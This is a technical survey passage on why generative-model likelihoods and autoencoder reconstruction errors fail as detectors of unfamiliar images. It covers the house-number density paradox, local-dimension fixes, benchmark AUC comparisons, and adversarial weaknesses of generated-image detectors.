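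To measure a photograph's reconstruction error with a GAN, one can search for the closest image the GAN can generate, as Defense-GAN does, or train an extra encoder. A large error can mean that the photograph is unfamiliar, that the search failed, or that the GAN fails to generate a common kind of image.

### House numbers and photographs

Flagging images as unfamiliar when they have low likelihood fails on a test that looks easy. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle photographs. Glow is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns an image into an equally long list of latent numbers, so its density can be computed exactly. They then computed the density Glow assigned to pictures of house numbers from SVHN, which it had never been trained on.

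The house numbers had higher densities than the photographs. The average negative base-2 logarithm of the density per pixel value, where lower means denser, was 2.39 for house numbers and 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs. Over 3,072 pixel values, this makes a typical house number about 10^994 times as dense as a typical photograph.

A VAE and a network that predicts each pixel from the previous ones also gave house numbers a higher density than their training images. Glow did the same when trained on faces or ImageNet photographs. Averaging five separately trained models did not help, and neither would stopping early, because house numbers had the higher density throughout training. The error does not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density.

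### Simple images have high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the result to the spread of pixel values. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but the house-number images vary less around it, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution the model learned.

The effect appears even in a model that treats each pixel value as an independent bell curve. If the model's variances match CIFAR-10's and both sets of images have the same averages, then, using the variances that Nalisnick and colleagues report, it would assign house numbers a density about 10^116 times that of photographs. This is far short of Glow's 10^994, so most of Glow's error must have another cause. Research cited in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that normalising flows rely heavily on fine local detail and on the similarity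 of neighbouring pixels. House numbers are mostly smooth, so each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours.

The density model of Guth and colleagues likewise assigns higher probability density to photographs of small objects on blank backgrounds than to detailed textures. An ideal compression program would give higher-density images shorter files, because its file length is the negative base-2 logarithm of the image's probability. Among the examples they plotted, a plain grey square had the highest density. An alarm that flags low-likelihood images would therefore reject a photograph of gravel before a plain grey square.

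Krusinga and colleagues found the same preference in GANs. The MNIST digits with the highest densities were all 1s, even when the GAN's training data contained no 1s. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits mostly had higher densities than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Nalisnick and colleagues raised the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey. An opponent could therefore get an unfamiliar image past the detector by lowering its contrast, while leaving it recognisable.

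### Density and probability mass

When trained on photographs, Glow assigns a high density to images of house numbers but does not generate them. This is possible because the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as its density.

If 1,000 independent numbers are each drawn from a standard bell curve, their joint density is highest at the origin, where every number is 0. But a sample's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so nearly all samples lie about √1,000, or 31.6, standard deviations away. The density at the origin is about 10^217 times that of a typical sample, yet fewer than one sample in 10^20 comes within 25 standard deviations of it.

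The volume of a thin shell at distance $r$ from the origin grows in proportion to $r^{999}$, while the density falls in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$. The probability of the shell is proportional to the product,

$$r^{999}e^{-r^2/2},$$

which is largest at $r = \sqrt{999}$, or about 31.6. Closer to the origin the density is higher, but there is almost no volume.

Among images, a plain grey square is like the origin, with a very high density but hardly any images near it. This suggests rejecting images with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. This would work very well for the bell curve, because the natural logarithm of the density varies by only about 22 from sample to sample and is 500 above the average at the origin.

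Guth and colleagues found that the probability densities of photographs vary enormously, with a long tail on the high side, rather than falling in a narrow band. An upper limit on density that accepts genuine pictures of small objects on white backgrounds would also accept many strange but simple images.

Researchers also disagree about whether this account explains the house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues cite an objection by Le Lan and Dinh that density depends on how one describes the data. For example, a number picked uniformly between 0 and 1 has the same density across that range, but its square is densest near 0. Squaring the number changes the density without changing the probability of any event.

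### Likelihood and local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues argue that images of house numbers have a high density but little probability because they vary in fewer directions than photographs. Suppose a model spreads its probability over a flat disc and a distant straight wire. The wire is as long as the disc is wide, and both are a ten-millionth of that length in thickness. If only one sample in a million comes from the wire, the density at its centre is still about ten times that at the centre of the disc, because the wire is thin in two directions and the disc in only one.

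Their detector accepts an image only if its density and local dimension are both high. A low density means that the image is improbable, and a high density with a low dimension suggests that it lies in a region too thin to hold much probability. Leung and colleagues support this idea by proving that local dimension is the rate at which the log probability in a small ball grows with the log of the ball's radius.

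The table compares this alarm with others. Each score is an AUC, which for a single measure is the chance that the alarm rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect alarm gives 1.

| Alarm | Photographs, then house numbers | Photographs, then faces | House numbers, then photographs | Clothing, then digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.073 |
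| Flow, corrected for complexity | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.939 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.666 |
| Flow, likelihood and dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.951 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.240 |
| Diffusion, reconstruction error | 0.876 | 0.630 | 0.984 | 0.970 |
| Diffusion, likelihood and dimension | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Normalised autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.887 | 0.948 | 0.995 |

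Each column heading lists the training images first and the unfamiliar images second. The photographs are from CIFAR-10.

Adding local dimension to likelihood fixes the house-number failure almost completely, without worsening results in the case that likelihood alone handles well. Faces are still difficult, with scores of about 0.65. The combined scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Kamkari and colleagues use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which nobody could choose in advance without examples of the unfamiliar images.

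The complexity correction adjusts an image's likelihood for how well the image compresses. The likelihood ratio compares an image's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model, trained on distorted images, so that simple background statistics cancel out. Both methods do worse than plain likelihood when the training images are house numbers, which suggests that their designers tailored them to the known failure.

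Likelihood ratios are also sensitive to brightness, so an opponent could defeat them by adjusting the lighting. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tested several CIFAR-10-trained versions on pictures of house numbers at different brightness levels. One version scored 0.913 at normal brightness but 0.296 at a fifth of it. Another fell from 0.995 on the darkest pictures to 0.312 on the brightest.

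Krusinga and colleagues propose a different repair: measuring the density of an image's latent code instead of its pixels. This measure omits the correction for stretching, and it gave CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than handwritten digits. The least likely photographs now had unusual content, such as a car with its bonnet open or an aeroplane against a green sky. This is much closer to what people mean by "unfamiliar", but the evidence comes from one small GAN and a network that had to estimate the density of digits the GAN could not generate.

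### Classifiers that reject inputs

A generative classifier, which compares the densities it has learned for each class, can also use them as an alarm. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built such classifiers from VAEs and gave them three rules for rejecting an image:

- The total density over all classes is too low.
- The density for the chosen class is too low.
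- The class probabilities differ too much from those that are usual for the chosen class.

For the density rules, the limit is a chosen number of standard deviations from the average for training images.

These classifiers resisted attacks better than ordinary ones, and the rejection rules caught many of the attacks that succeeded. But the fully generative classifiers were tested against attacks only on MNIST digits and on telling aeroplanes from frogs. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, two of them labelled fewer than half of the unmanipulated images correctly. In the main tests, the attackers did not know about the rejection rules.

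Fetaya and colleagues explain why the second rule is weak for photographs. With ten classes, a classifier is 99.999% certain of a label if the natural logarithm of the density is about 14 higher for that class than for each of the others. A difference of 14 is tiny compared with the ordinary variation in log density between images, so even a confidently wrong label hardly makes an image look improbable.

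Because these classifiers give high densities to blends of CIFAR-10 photographs, as described in the previous section, a density threshold fails to flag the blends as unfamiliar. Every blend of 1,179 pairs passed the threshold, although it rejected 21.4% of real test photographs. On MNIST, only 0.5% of pairs had all their blends pass. When the researchers put CIFAR-10 photographs behind the digits, the classifier still labelled 98% of test images correctly, but its densities could no longer be used to detect the blends. The varied backgrounds therefore cause the failure, even when the classes are easy to distinguish.

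### Strange images reconstructed well

Reconstruction error only partly avoids the preference for simple images, and it has two failures of its own. First, an autoencoder can reconstruct images unlike any in its training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that PCA and linear autoencoders perfectly reconstruct some points arbitrarily far from all the training data.

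Their simplest example also covers a nonlinear network. Suppose the training points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent number can reconstruct them perfectly by storing each point's position along the diagonal. It then reconstructs (1,000, 1,000) perfectly too, because nothing in the training restricted it to points between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Even so, two CIFAR-10-sized images can be 55 units apart, while the typical photographs in an earlier example were about 14 apart.

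Autoencoders also tend to reconstruct inputs that fall in gaps in their training data. In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) simulated a search for a new particle, and the autoencoder failed to flag the collisions that produced it. These collisions differ from ordinary ones only in having one particular combined mass, and a network trained on lower and higher masses tends to fill in the values between. An image autoencoder can fail to flag half-cats for the same reason.

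### Ordinary images reconstructed badly

The second failure is a false alarm on ordinary images near a seam, where the encoder has to separate neighbouring images to fit the data into its latent space. If the data form a circle of radius 1 and the code is a single number, some pair of opposite points must share a code, as in the loop of car pictures. The decoder returns one point for both, and that point must be at least 1 unit away from one of them. Training cannot remove this error, even though both points are ordinary.

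Adding a second latent number removes the seam, but it also lets the autoencoder reconstruct the empty centre of the circle. Batson and colleagues found that extra latent dimensions do not solve the overall problem. They also cite the LHC Olympics, a contest to find hidden particles in collider data. No autoencoder found the true anomalies before the organisers revealed the answers, and several flagged anomalies in data that contained none.

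*Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders* (2025) proposes giving the latent space the same shape as the data, such as a circle for data on a circle, so that the autoencoder has no seam and no spare dimensions. This suits physics, where theory often gives the shape, but nobody knows the shape of the set of photographs. The multiple latent spaces of Coomans and colleagues do not require knowing the shape in advance, and could remove seams by covering the data in overlapping pieces.

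The normalised autoencoder in the table addresses the problem that autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar images well. It treats reconstruction error as a negative log probability, up to a constant. Because probabilities must add up to 1, training has to raise the error away from the data as well as lower it on the data. It had by far the best score on faces, 0.887, though Kamkari and colleagues note that it generates worse images.

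Other repairs have clearer drawbacks. Bouman and Heskes report that adding a memory of typical codes limits how well an autoencoder can reconstruct strange images but makes its reconstructions much worse in general. They also found that checking whether a code lies near the codes of ordinary images can fail, because a strange image can have an ordinary code. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for systems that learn by trial and error, cautions against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

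### Detectors of generated images

Some detectors of AI-generated images reverse the usual test and treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image is synthetic. A diffusion model or its autoencoder tends to reconstruct generated images more accurately than real photographs, because generated images already lie in or near the range of such models.

In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested three such detectors on pictures from four image generators. The detectors were reliable on unaltered pictures, but their accuracy fell to almost zero when attackers who knew the detector made imperceptible changes to the pictures. These changes could make a detector mistake real photographs for generated pictures, or generated pictures for real photographs.

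Image changes designed to fool one detector reduced the others to about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, even when the attacker knew neither the target's method nor its training data. Adversarial training and diffusion purification gave little protection. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the difference in reconstruction error between real and generated images, which is so small that a tiny change to the image can mask it.
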